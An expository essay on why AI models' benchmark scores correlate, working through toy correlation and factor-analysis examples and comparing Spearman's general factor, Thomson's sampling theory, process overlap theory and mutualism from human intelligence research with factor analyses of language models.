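# Why AI Abilities Correlate Across Models: The Competing Explanations

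## The correlations to be explained and the terms needed to discuss them

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, even when the benchmarks seem to test different abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. One might contain competition mathematics problems, another bugs in real software for the model to fix, and another graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

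Epoch AI also sorted its benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's place on one benchmark therefore predicts its place on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as on one from the same category. This small gap needs explaining because, if mathematical and coding ability were largely separate and each benchmark measured only its own, a model's place on a mathematics benchmark would predict its place on a coding benchmark much less well than its place on another mathematics benchmark.

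These figures are based on limited data. Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and its newsletter version, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives 15. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and including models with widely spread release dates raises the correlations. The second decimal place is therefore not meaningful, but the pattern is more reliable because other researchers find it with other models and tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) could compare eight benchmarks with one another, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, from 0.42 to 0.96.

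### From a table of scores to a correlation

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. For many benchmarks, the score is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. Some metrics compare the answer with a key, and others use a second AI model to grade free text.

To study several benchmarks together, researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Real tables are missing many scores. Krakauer's covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells hold a score, because developers stop running old benchmarks on new models and the new benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out. The invented table below is complete.

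| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 70 |

A correlation compares two columns row by row. Epoch AI uses rank correlation, which first replaces each score with its rank in the column, from 1 for the lowest to 5 for the highest. From lowest to highest, the models rank A, B, C, D, E in mathematics, and the order in coding is the same except that A and B trade places. The rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With five models, this is 1 − S/20. For mathematics and coding, S is 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 0.9. Mathematics and history correlate at 0.7, because model C ranks two places higher in history and D and E each rank one place lower. Coding and history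 correlate at 0.6.

The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves to measure how closely the points lie along a straight line. Epoch AI preferred ranks because progress on benchmarks is not linear. Once models approach a perfect score, large improvements produce only small gains in score.

Psychologists say that a set of tests has a positive manifold when all or nearly all of the tests correlate positively with one another. The tests in the toy table have one, and so do human intelligence tests, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904.

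A correlation depends on which models are included as well as on which two tests are compared. The three strongest models in the toy table rank C, D, E in mathematics and D, E, C in history. When only these three are included, the correlation falls from 0.7 to −0.5, although neither the models themselves nor the questions have changed.

### The general factor

With 15 benchmarks there are 105 pairs, too many to consider one by one, so researchers summarize them. Principal component analysis gives each model a new score, called the first principal component, which is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. It sets the weights so that this sum captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. A second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

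Two numbers describe the result. A benchmark's loading expresses how strongly its scores are related to the component. The share of variance is the part of all the variation in the table that the component accounts for. On the ranks in the toy table, the first component has loadings of 0.96 for mathematics, 0.93 for coding and 0.83 for history. These are correlations between each benchmark and the component. Squaring them gives 0.92, 0.86 and 0.69, and the average of the squares, 82%, is the share of variance. (Some authors use "loading" for the raw weights, which run lower. Krakauer reports loadings of about 0.45 for five benchmarks, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.95.)

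Factor analysis has a similar purpose to principal component analysis, but it assumes that some variation is specific to each benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is a language model's benchmark scores, f is its standing on one or more unobserved factors, L is the loadings, and e is whatever is specific to each benchmark, such as odd instructions or a strict answer format. Principal component analysis has no e term and treats all variation as shared, so a benchmark's quirks can affect the component.

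If one dimension summarises what a whole set of tests has in common, it is a general factor, known as g in human testing. AI benchmarks yield a large one, though its size varies a good deal from study to study:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks; one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76.
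- Krakauer found 90% for the first component, with 19 models and five benchmarks.
- A larger collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, gave about half.

In human testing, the usual figure is 40 to 60%. The percentages from AI studies vary with the tests and models included and with how the analyst fills in missing scores, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as a fact about AI models in general.

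### A summary is not yet a cause

A large general factor shows that one number can summarize many, but it does not show why. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use two examples to distinguish a factor that causes the scores from one that only summarizes them. Readings from mediocre thermometers in many different places will correlate, and a factor analysis of those readings will yield one large factor. That factor is temperature, a real quantity that causes every reading to vary. An economic index also combines many figures into one, but it is calculated from companies' results and does not cause them.

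Temperature is a common cause, meaning a single variable that differs from case to case and moves all the readings together. The question for AI benchmarks is whether their general factor is more like the temperature or the index. Psychologists have argued over the same question about g for a century. They have at least three models that produce a positive manifold, and only one of them requires a general ability.

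Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI abilities would correlate. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the models came to differ rather than more factor analysis of the same scores.

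### How models come to differ

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called parameters or weights, which largely determine the model's output for a given input. The open models in Desai and colleagues' sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the first and more expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights when it makes mistakes. Post-training refines the result, for instance with further training on selected examples or with rewards for good answers. Compute is the calculation needed to train or run a model, though the word can also mean the hardware that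 does it. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, so a series of checkpoints records how the model developed.

Developers make different choices at each of these points, and those choices leave some models ahead of others. Every explanation of the correlations must be based on differences between models, because a feature that every model has to the same degree cannot make their scores correlate.

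The rule follows from how correlations are calculated. Suppose all five models in the toy table acquire the same new skill, and it adds ten points to every score. The gaps between models don't change, so all three correlations stay the same. Correlations therefore don't measure a strength that all the models share equally, however much it raises their scores.

Most leading language models use the same kind of network, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Neither shared feature can produce the positive manifold on its own, though Krakauer names both as possible sources. If every model had the same architecture and had learned equally well from the same text, those facts would raise all the scores without changing the correlations. But a shared feature can determine how many abilities are affected by a difference between models. Perhaps extra compute improves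 both mathematics and coding in a transformer that learns from general text, but would improve only one of them in some other design. In that case, the models differ in compute, and the architecture and text explain why that difference affects both abilities.

The same rule applies to people. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that someone could know exactly how humans do arithmetic and still not know why some do it better than others. Conversely, the amount of practice may explain much of the difference in skill between chess players but very little about how anyone plays.

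### Removing a third variable

Partial correlation is a way to test whether a suspected difference between models explains why two scores correlate. It is the correlation left between the scores after removing the part of each that a third variable, in this case that difference, predicts.

Suppose that the toy models used steadily more training compute, from A with the least to E with the most. We can predict each model's coding rank from its compute and record how far its actual rank is above or below the prediction. We then do the same for history and correlate the two sets of gaps. Removing the effect of compute in this way lowers the correlation between coding and history from 0.6 to about −0.1. Models that rank higher than predicted in coding have almost no tendency to do so in history, so the differences in compute are enough to account for the agreement between the two benchmarks.

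"Enough to account for" is a weaker claim than "the cause of", because compute might be a proxy for something else that changed along with it, such as better training methods. A crude measure of the third variable will also leave some correlation that a better measure would remove.

The harder problem is that controlling for compute can remove the effect being investigated. Suppose compute builds a general problem-solving ability that raises scores in both coding and history. Controlling for compute would then remove much of the correlation, even though the general ability caused it. A partial correlation near zero is equally consistent with this explanation and with one in which compute improves many separate skills.

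### The candidate explanations

Each of the explanations on offer picks out a different way for models to differ, or a different way for the tests to register it:

- Models differ in a common ability that nearly all tasks draw on.
- Models with more training compute and later release dates do better at almost everything, so a table that mixes large with small and new with old will show strong correlations.
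- Some developers have more or better training data across many subjects, or train on more material that resembles the benchmark tasks.
- The models that developers build and release, and the tests that researchers choose to run on them, make up a selection in which scores agree more than they would in a wider one.
- Tasks in different subjects need some of the same subskills, such as following instructions or keeping track of a long text, and a model that lacks one of these loses points on all of them.
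- Benchmarks share answer formats and scoring methods, and models differ in how well they cope with these, whatever the subject.
- Skills help each other during training, so a model that gets ahead in one area gains in others too.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, as van der Maas and colleagues allow for human intelligence. Some describe different steps in the same causal chain. For example, more compute might strengthen a subskill, that subskill might make others easier to learn, and a shared multiple-choice format might then make the scores correlate more strongly than the skills do.

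## Human intelligence tests: three explanations that fit the same correlations

Several of these explanations are older than AI. Psychologists have proposed three explanations for the positive correlations among human test scores, known as the positive manifold: a general ability that affects all the scores, small processes that different tests share, and abilities that help one another grow. Each explanation has a simple mathematical model, and all three models can produce the same table of correlations.

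### Spearman's common cause

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared preparatory school pupils on four school subjects, ability to tell musical tones apart, and musical talent. Every pair of measures correlated positively.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
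| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman was struck more by the order of the correlations than by their size. When the measures are arranged from classics to music, the correlations shrink towards the right and bottom of the table, apart from a couple of ties and one reversal in the mathematics row. He called this pattern a hierarchy and concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He did not try to identify the function in that paper.

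In modern notation, his model is the factor model with a single factor:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is a person's score on test i, g is the person's general ability, λ_i is the test's loading, and e_i is everything that affects only that test. Suppose the scores and g each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the e terms are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is then the average, across people, of x_1 times x_2. This product expands to λ_1λ_2g² plus three terms that each contain an e. Those three terms average 0 and g² averages 1, so the correlation is the product of the loadings, λ_1λ_2.

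Spearman's table comes close to this. Fitting one factor to it gives loadings of about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Classics and music should therefore correlate at 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06.

The model also accounts for the hierarchy. If each correlation is the product of two loadings, then classics' correlation with any other measure should be about 1.5 times music's, the ratio of their loadings (0.96/0.65). The actual ratios are 1.46 for French, 1.53 for English, 1.37 for mathematics and 1.65 for pitch. Spearman took such proportionality between columns as evidence for a general ability.

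Spearman also found that a single shared ability did not fully explain the correlations. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French pair had in common. A single shared ability would have given a correlation of 1. Closely related subjects had something in common that the others lacked. Psychologists now call these shared influences group factors, and modern versions of Spearman's model place them between the individual tests and g.

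### Thomson's dice

The one-factor model implies a hierarchy, but other models can produce one too. Thomson (1916) demonstrated this with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. Each test score is the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlate if some of the dice count towards both. If one test uses n_1 dice, another uses n_2, and they share s dice, their correlation is s/√(n_1n_2). Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24.

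Thomson built ten tests from 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five, so there was no general factor. Yet the resulting correlations formed a hierarchy. They differed by only 0.016 on average from those of ten tests that did have a general factor, and Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets of correlations apart.

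Then he and his students threw the dice, 5,220 in all, to produce scores for an imaginary class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion compared the columns of a table, after a correction for sampling error, and he took a value close to 1 as proof of a general factor. The dice scores gave an average value of 1.04, which passed by his rules, although only four pairs of columns met his standard for inclusion.

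Thomson wrote that general ability might well exist, but that the correlations could not show whether it did. He acknowledged that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and in later work he left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary critical of Thomson, writes that Thomson came to regard chance overlap as the more likely account of the mind.

The later version became known as sampling theory. Suppose that the mind contains N small processes, which Thomson called bonds. They are independent of one another, and people differ equally in each. One test draws on each process with probability p_1, and another does so with probability p_2. On average the tests use p_1N and p_2N processes and have p_1p_2N in common. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

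r = p_1p_2N / √(p_1N × p_2N) = √(p_1p_2)

If one test uses 49 of 100 processes and another uses 64, they have about 31 in common on average, and the expected correlation is √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.56.

A one-factor model fits this exactly. The square roots of the shares are 0.7 and 0.8, and a general ability with those loadings would also give a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a third test draws on a quarter of the processes, its loading is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, and its expected correlations with the other two tests are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The same holds for any number of tests. A factor analyst would find a clear general factor in the scores, although the simulated mind contains only independent processes.

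In this model, g is close to a person's total across all N processes in the pool, because the correlation between that total and a test is √p, which is the test's loading on g.

Tredoux argues that this concedes Spearman's point, because a process that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and the share of processes that a test uses is its g loading. He is right about the loadings mathematically, but the two models still differ about people. In Spearman's model, two people with the same g have the same general ability, whereas in Thomson's, two people with the same total may owe it to entirely different processes, and strengthening one process would help only with the tests that use it.

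### Process overlap theory

Thomson never said what the bonds were, and for decades most psychologists preferred Spearman's account. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model in an updated version, in which a person's mental capacity depends on the total number of bonds. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) then showed how to estimate that capacity from test scores. It found that the bonds model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

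The bonds still had no psychological content. In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version in which the bonds are mental processes. Some of these processes belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial processing. Others are executive processes that tasks in many domains require, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back an obvious but wrong response. Tests from different domains correlate because they require some of the same executive processes, and tests from the same domain correlate more strongly because they also share domain-specific processes. The theory therefore accounts for group factors, which the traditional bonds model does not.

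Test scores can all correlate even if no single process is used in every test. For example, one test might need goal maintenance and inhibition, another inhibition and task switching, and a third task switching and goal maintenance. If the three processes are independent and each score is the sum of two of them, every pair of tests shares one process and correlates at 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 fits all three correlations perfectly, even though no process is used in all three tests.

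Process overlap theory models test performance with products as well as sums. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory's formula for the probability that a person answers a test item correctly. The formula adds strengths and weaknesses within a domain, so one good spatial process can make up for a poor one, but it multiplies probabilities across domains. If someone has a 0.9 chance of coping with a spatial puzzle's spatial demands and a 0.5 chance of coping with its executive ones, their chance of answering correctly is 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 0.5, whereas raising the executive chance to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81.

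Executive processes are a bottleneck in the sense that a person who is weak in them loses marks on verbal, spatial and numerical items, however good their more specialised skills are. The theory's weak spot is its account of these processes. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 version treated them as a black box, and that psychologists disagree about what they are, how many there are and how to measure them.

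### Mutualism

Spearman and Thomson both described abilities at a single moment. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) modelled how abilities develop, using mathematics from ecology. A healthy lake may have both clear water and a wide variety of plants and fish. A factor analysis of many lakes could yield a general "lake factor", but ecologists can explain the pattern by how the parts of a lake affect each other.

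The same may be true of mental abilities. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. The name for this view is mutualism, and its growth equation is

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

The left side is the rate at which skill i grows. On the right, x_i is the skill's current level, a_i sets its speed of growth, and K_i is the limit it would reach without help from other skills. The first term produces an S-shaped curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as the skill approaches K_i. The second term adds the help from every other skill j, where M_ij is how strongly skill j contributes to skill i.

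Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j. Each skill ends at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. For all the skills together, the solution is

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where x and K are lists of final levels and limits, M is the table of couplings and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The growth speeds and starting levels have dropped out, so in this model a slow starter ends up in the same place as a fast one with the same limits.

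With only two skills and a coupling of 0.3 in each direction, the equations are x_1 = K_1 + 0.3x_2 and x_2 = K_2 + 0.3x_1. Solving them gives

x_1 = (K_1 + 0.3K_2)/0.91 and x_2 = (0.3K_1 + K_2)/0.91

Each skill's final level depends on both limits. If two people differ only in their limit for the first skill, by two points, the person with the higher limit ends up 2.2 points higher on that skill and about 0.7 points higher on the second. Suppose the limits are uncorrelated across people and have the same variance, V. The covariance of the two skills is (0.3 + 0.3)V/0.91², and the variance of each is (1 + 0.09)V/0.91². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, between the skills, even though their limits are uncorrelated.

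The couplings in this model are the same for everyone, so they cannot produce a correlation on their own. People differ in their limits, and the couplings spread the effect of each limit to the other skills. One person may score well on all the tests because of an exceptionally high limit for memory, another because of a high limit for language, and a third because none of their limits is low.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. With couplings of just 0.05 and uncorrelated limits, the skills correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data. They then removed the couplings and made the limits correlate at 0.5, which imitates a general ability, and factor analysis gave much the same result. When they drew the couplings at random, so that about a fifth were negative, the correlations varied more but remained mostly positive. Stronger coupling within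 groups of skills than between them produced group factors with a general factor above them, as in real intelligence data.

### Why correlations at one moment cannot decide

Three models can produce a table of sixteen tests in which every pair correlates at 0.51. In the first, every test has a loading of 0.71 on a general ability. In the second, each test draws a random 51% from a pool of independent processes. In the third, sixteen skills have uncorrelated limits of equal variance and are linked by couplings of 0.05. Testing more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show which model is right, because all three predict the same figure.

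A mutualism model with equal couplings implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. But van der Maas and colleagues point out that other patterns of coupling, such as a circle in which each skill helps only its neighbours, have no equivalent factor model. In practice, this difference is of limited use for telling the explanations apart, because each has many versions. If one version fails to fit a table of correlations, its supporters can add group factors, change the overlaps or adjust the couplings.

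The scores might hold more information than their correlations do. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online research note, suggests a geometric test. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface within the space of all possible scores, whereas a large pool of independent processes seems to impose no such restriction. One difficulty is that Spearman's theory also includes a specific ability for each test, and these abilities, if they are stable, would also spread people's expected scores away from the surface.

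Comparing how well the models fit has not settled the matter either. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues fitted several models to data from the WAIS-III, a common adult intelligence test. A network in which subtests link directly to one another fitted better than a model with g at the top. But Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, report an argument that factor models of this kind are special cases of network models, which would give the network more freedom to fit. The links between subtests are also ambiguous. Van der Maas and colleagues interpret them as abilities influencing each other, while Schmank and colleagues interpret them as processes that the subtests share.

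### Reflective and formative readings of g

The three models also differ on whether the general factor causes the test scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings (the reflective reading), or only summarises them, as an economic index summarises economic data (the formative reading). Spearman's model requires the reflective reading. Process overlap theory and mutualism fit the formative reading, because the first attributes the correlations to overlapping processes and the second to couplings between abilities.

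On the reflective reading, if g is the only reason two tests correlate, their partial correlation must be zero when g is held constant. Schmank and colleagues call this local independence. The formative reading gives no reason to expect it. But a zero would not prove that g is a cause, because an index can also account for all the shared variation, as the total of Thomson's processes nearly does.

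The reflective reading also raises the question of what g is. Spearman later suggested mental energy. Other researchers have proposed the speed of information processing, working memory, control of attention, brain size and the functioning of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. None has won general acceptance as the single cause. Brain size, for example, would explain only around 16% of the variation in adult intelligence, based on a correlation of about 0.4 that Tredoux cites. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues say the main objection to g as a cause is that researchers still haven't agreed on what it is after a century of research.

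Defenders of g have several replies. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whose 1998 book is a standard defence of g, described it only as a biologically based variable. Others say that g is useful because it predicts success in education and work, whatever it turns out to be, or that using a statistical model doesn't commit anyone to a view about what exists. The predictions are real and matter to anyone who uses the tests, but they don't favour the reflective reading, because an index can predict too. The failure to identify g also doesn't show that g doesn't exist, and it becomes a serious problem only if researchers have looked in the right places with good enough measures.

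### Evidence from change over time

Mutualism is a theory of development, so a natural way to test it is to measure how people change. Suppose researchers test the same children on vocabulary and reasoning twice, a year or two apart. If vocabulary helps reasoning grow, children who start with larger vocabularies should gain more in reasoning than others with the same initial reasoning score. Likewise, if reasoning helps vocabulary grow, children who start with better reasoning should gain more vocabulary than others with the same initial vocabulary score. If a fixed general ability alone explains the correlation, neither skill influences the other's growth.

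Such a result would be better evidence than a single round of testing, but general ability could still explain it. No test measures reasoning perfectly, so a child's vocabulary score provides information about general ability that the reasoning score misses. If general ability speeds up learning, vocabulary could predict gains in reasoning without contributing to them.

In a classic 1949 study, the psychologist Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. The correlation with scores at 18 rose during childhood and was high by age 11. Van der Maas and colleagues obtain the same pattern from their equations, because early scores in the model depend on starting levels and growth speeds, which don't affect the level a person finally reaches. They count this in favour of mutualism, since theories of g usually explain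 little about development.

The study offers only limited evidence about mutualism because it compares scores at different ages, whereas mutualism is a claim about different abilities. Tests for infants also differ greatly from tests for adults, so a low correlation between them may not show anything about how abilities influence each other.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that developmental evidence counts against mutualism. If correlations build up as abilities strengthen each other, they should be weaker in young children, yet he found the general factor to be stable from the age of three. He also thought it very unlikely that many separate couplings would produce correlations that one factor can explain. If mutualism were right, some pairs of tests should still correlate after the factor has been removed, but in several datasets he found no such correlations.

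Han van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong. The 2017 review by van der Maas, Kan and colleagues describes this reply, so the account of the dispute comes from one side. The mathematics supports them on the remainders, because equal couplings produce exactly the correlations of a one-factor model and leave no remainders. But equal couplings are a special case. In the 2006 simulations, the more the couplings varied, the more factors were needed to describe the scores. Gignac's observation is therefore a problem for mutualism with very uneven couplings, but much less of one for mutualism in general.

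His argument about age depends on when most of the mutual help happens. The growth equation has no units of time, so it doesn't specify the age by which the correlations should appear. A stable general factor from age three would rule out versions in which most of the help comes after that age.

### Evidence from interventions

An experiment that changes one ability and measures the others can help distinguish the three models, because they predict different effects. In the general-ability model of the sixteen-test example, raising general ability by one standard deviation would raise every test score by 0.71 standard deviations, while practice that affected only one test would not change the other scores. In the sampling model, strengthening a single process would immediately improve scores on the roughly half of the tests that draw on it. In the mutualism model, raising the limit of one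 skill by one point would eventually raise that skill by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19.

The last figure is small for abilities that correlate at 0.51. The correlations are much larger than the transfer because each skill gets a small boost from fifteen others, and the same fifteen boost its neighbours. Van der Maas and colleagues note that transfer between abilities in human development is often weak and limited to related skills. This is consistent with mutualism, which needs only weak couplings, many of which can be zero.

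Weak transfer also fits the other explanations. Spearman's model predicts no transfer if training improves only what is specific to a test, and sampling theory predicts transfer to the tests that use the trained processes. The pattern and timing of the gains would be more informative than their average size. Sampling theory predicts that gains appear immediately and only where processes are shared, whereas mutualism predicts that they build up gradually.

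Short training programmes may be a poor test of mutualism. In the model, the final skill levels depend only on each skill's limit and the couplings between skills. If training raises a skill without changing its limit, the skill will drift back down, and any benefit to other skills will fade with it.

### Evidence from tests that do not overlap

Of the three explanations, only sampling theory predicts that tests with no processes in common would be uncorrelated. A general ability would keep such tests correlated, and so would abilities that strengthen each other during development. The prediction is hard to check because nobody seems able to build a test of one process alone. Even a simple reaction-time task requires a person to understand the instructions, pay attention and press the right key.

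Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck nevertheless thought that existing tests were enough to refute sampling theory. If the theory were right, complex tests should have the highest loadings on g because they draw on the most processes, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Spearman had already found an example in his pupils' ability to tell two tones apart, which correlated at 0.66 with their standing in classics. Jensen and Eysenck also pointed to tests whose correlations don't match how much they seem to have in common. Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem to share little but correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Finally, they argued that losing widely shared processes should cause general impairment, but brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability.

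Supporters of sampling theory have answers of varying strength. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether the findings behind the objections are robust. Process overlap theory drops the assumption that tests draw on processes at random. A narrow test can then have a high loading if it depends heavily on executive processes, and two digit tests can differ if one needs more executive control. Damage to a process that serves a single domain would cause a specific impairment. The theory can therefore accommodate the findings, but it would be more convincing if its supporters specified in advance which processes each test needs. Jensen had rejected sampling theory, but van der Maas and colleagues observe that he used similar arguments when he later discussed whether g was a single thing.

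Researchers can also measure the processes that tests are supposed to share and see whether those processes explain the correlations. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, using data from 228 adults aged 18 to 30. The participants had taken 18 short tests of reasoning, speed and memory, and had done computer tasks that measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions. In each task, the researchers separated the slowing caused by harder conditions from each person's general response speed.

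If different tests correlate because of different executive processes, each kind of attention should account for its own part of the correlations. Troche and colleagues found that the two kinds of attention and decision speed all explained the same part, and none contributed separately. This result fits a general ability better and counts against process overlap theory as they tested it. But they measured only two kinds of attention, and they note that other executive processes might behave as the theory predicts.

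### Combining the explanations

These results are consistent with more than one explanation. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues present a model that combines several explanations. In this model, abilities help each other during development, tests draw on several abilities at once, and the environment amplifies early advantages, as when a child who plays basketball well gets better coaching and improves further.

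The combined model also gives some abilities more influence than others. Working memory, for instance, may have strong links to many other skills, and could then correlate almost perfectly with the general factor. That would not show that working memory is g, the common cause Spearman had in mind, because a central ability in a network both influences the others and depends on them.

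## The general factor in language models and the case for a common ability

Spearman's explanation, which applies to AI with little change, is that a model that does well on one benchmark does well on others because models differ in a single ability that nearly all the tasks need. Krakauer calls the statistical factor psychometric g, and a capacity that causes the scores psychological g. Language models clearly have psychometric g, but whether they have psychological g is disputed.

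### What the ability would be

The best argument for a common ability starts from pretraining, in which language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. As Kearns notes, text from the internet records human thinking, such as political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of facts. Some procedures would help a model predict all of these kinds of text, such as keeping track of what a passage has already established or working out the rule behind a few examples, though a model could also learn a separate trick for each kind. If some models learn these shared procedures better than others, they will do better at almost everything. Early language models fit this account. Epoch AI points out that models trained to predict loosely filtered web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

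The ability itself is harder to specify. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, suggest a shared efficiency in processing information and solving problems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests a more specific candidate, the longest text over which a system can keep its reasoning coherent. This is easier to test, because researchers could measure it separately and check whether it accounts for the correlations. Until someone does, a common ability in AI, like g in people, is inferred only from the correlations it is meant to explain.

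If a common ability explains the positive manifold, a model's general score should also predict how well it does on a test that no developer has prepared it for. And when a developer improves the common ability, scores should rise even in subjects the developer didn't target.

### Two early factor analyses

Ilić and Gignac studied models the way psychologists study people who take a set of tests. They used scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were near copies of others, so the researchers used a clustering method to remove redundant ones. They then dropped some that were no longer on the site, followed by those with similar names and the same number of parameters. This left 591 models, most of them small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters.

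The study used 12 tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving new problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. All the tests correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

The planned four-ability model failed because it gave some negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted poorly. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor behind all 12 tests, a smaller factor behind the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Its general factor accounted for 66% of the variance and had an omega hierarchical of 0.94.

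Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. It is higher than 66% because what the tests share accumulates when their scores are added, while what is specific to each test partly cancels out. A value of 0.94 means that ranking these models by total score is almost the same as ranking them by the general factor. That is a good reason to use a total score, but it doesn't show that a common ability exists. Sixteen tests that each draw on a random 51% of a pool of independent processes, as in Thomson's theory, would also have an omega hierarchical of 0.94.

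Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why the correlations are stronger in models than in people. The tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so random error weakens the correlations less. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good test battery for people, and none measured spatial ability. Nine of the 12 scores came from parts of one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

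They named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement. Gignac had argued elsewhere that an intelligence test must be novel to the test-taker, and that, because of how language models are trained, there was better evidence for achievement than for intelligence in them. A student who has worked through years of past papers may do well in an exam without being good at unfamiliar problems. The tests could not separate the two, since two of the three reasoning tests were school mathematics. Achievement could also produce a large general factor if some developers had better training data in every subject.

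Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had reached a different result in a smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests. The average correlation was 0.56, and they settled on three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, reaching 0.70 on an index for which Ilić and Gignac required at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors.

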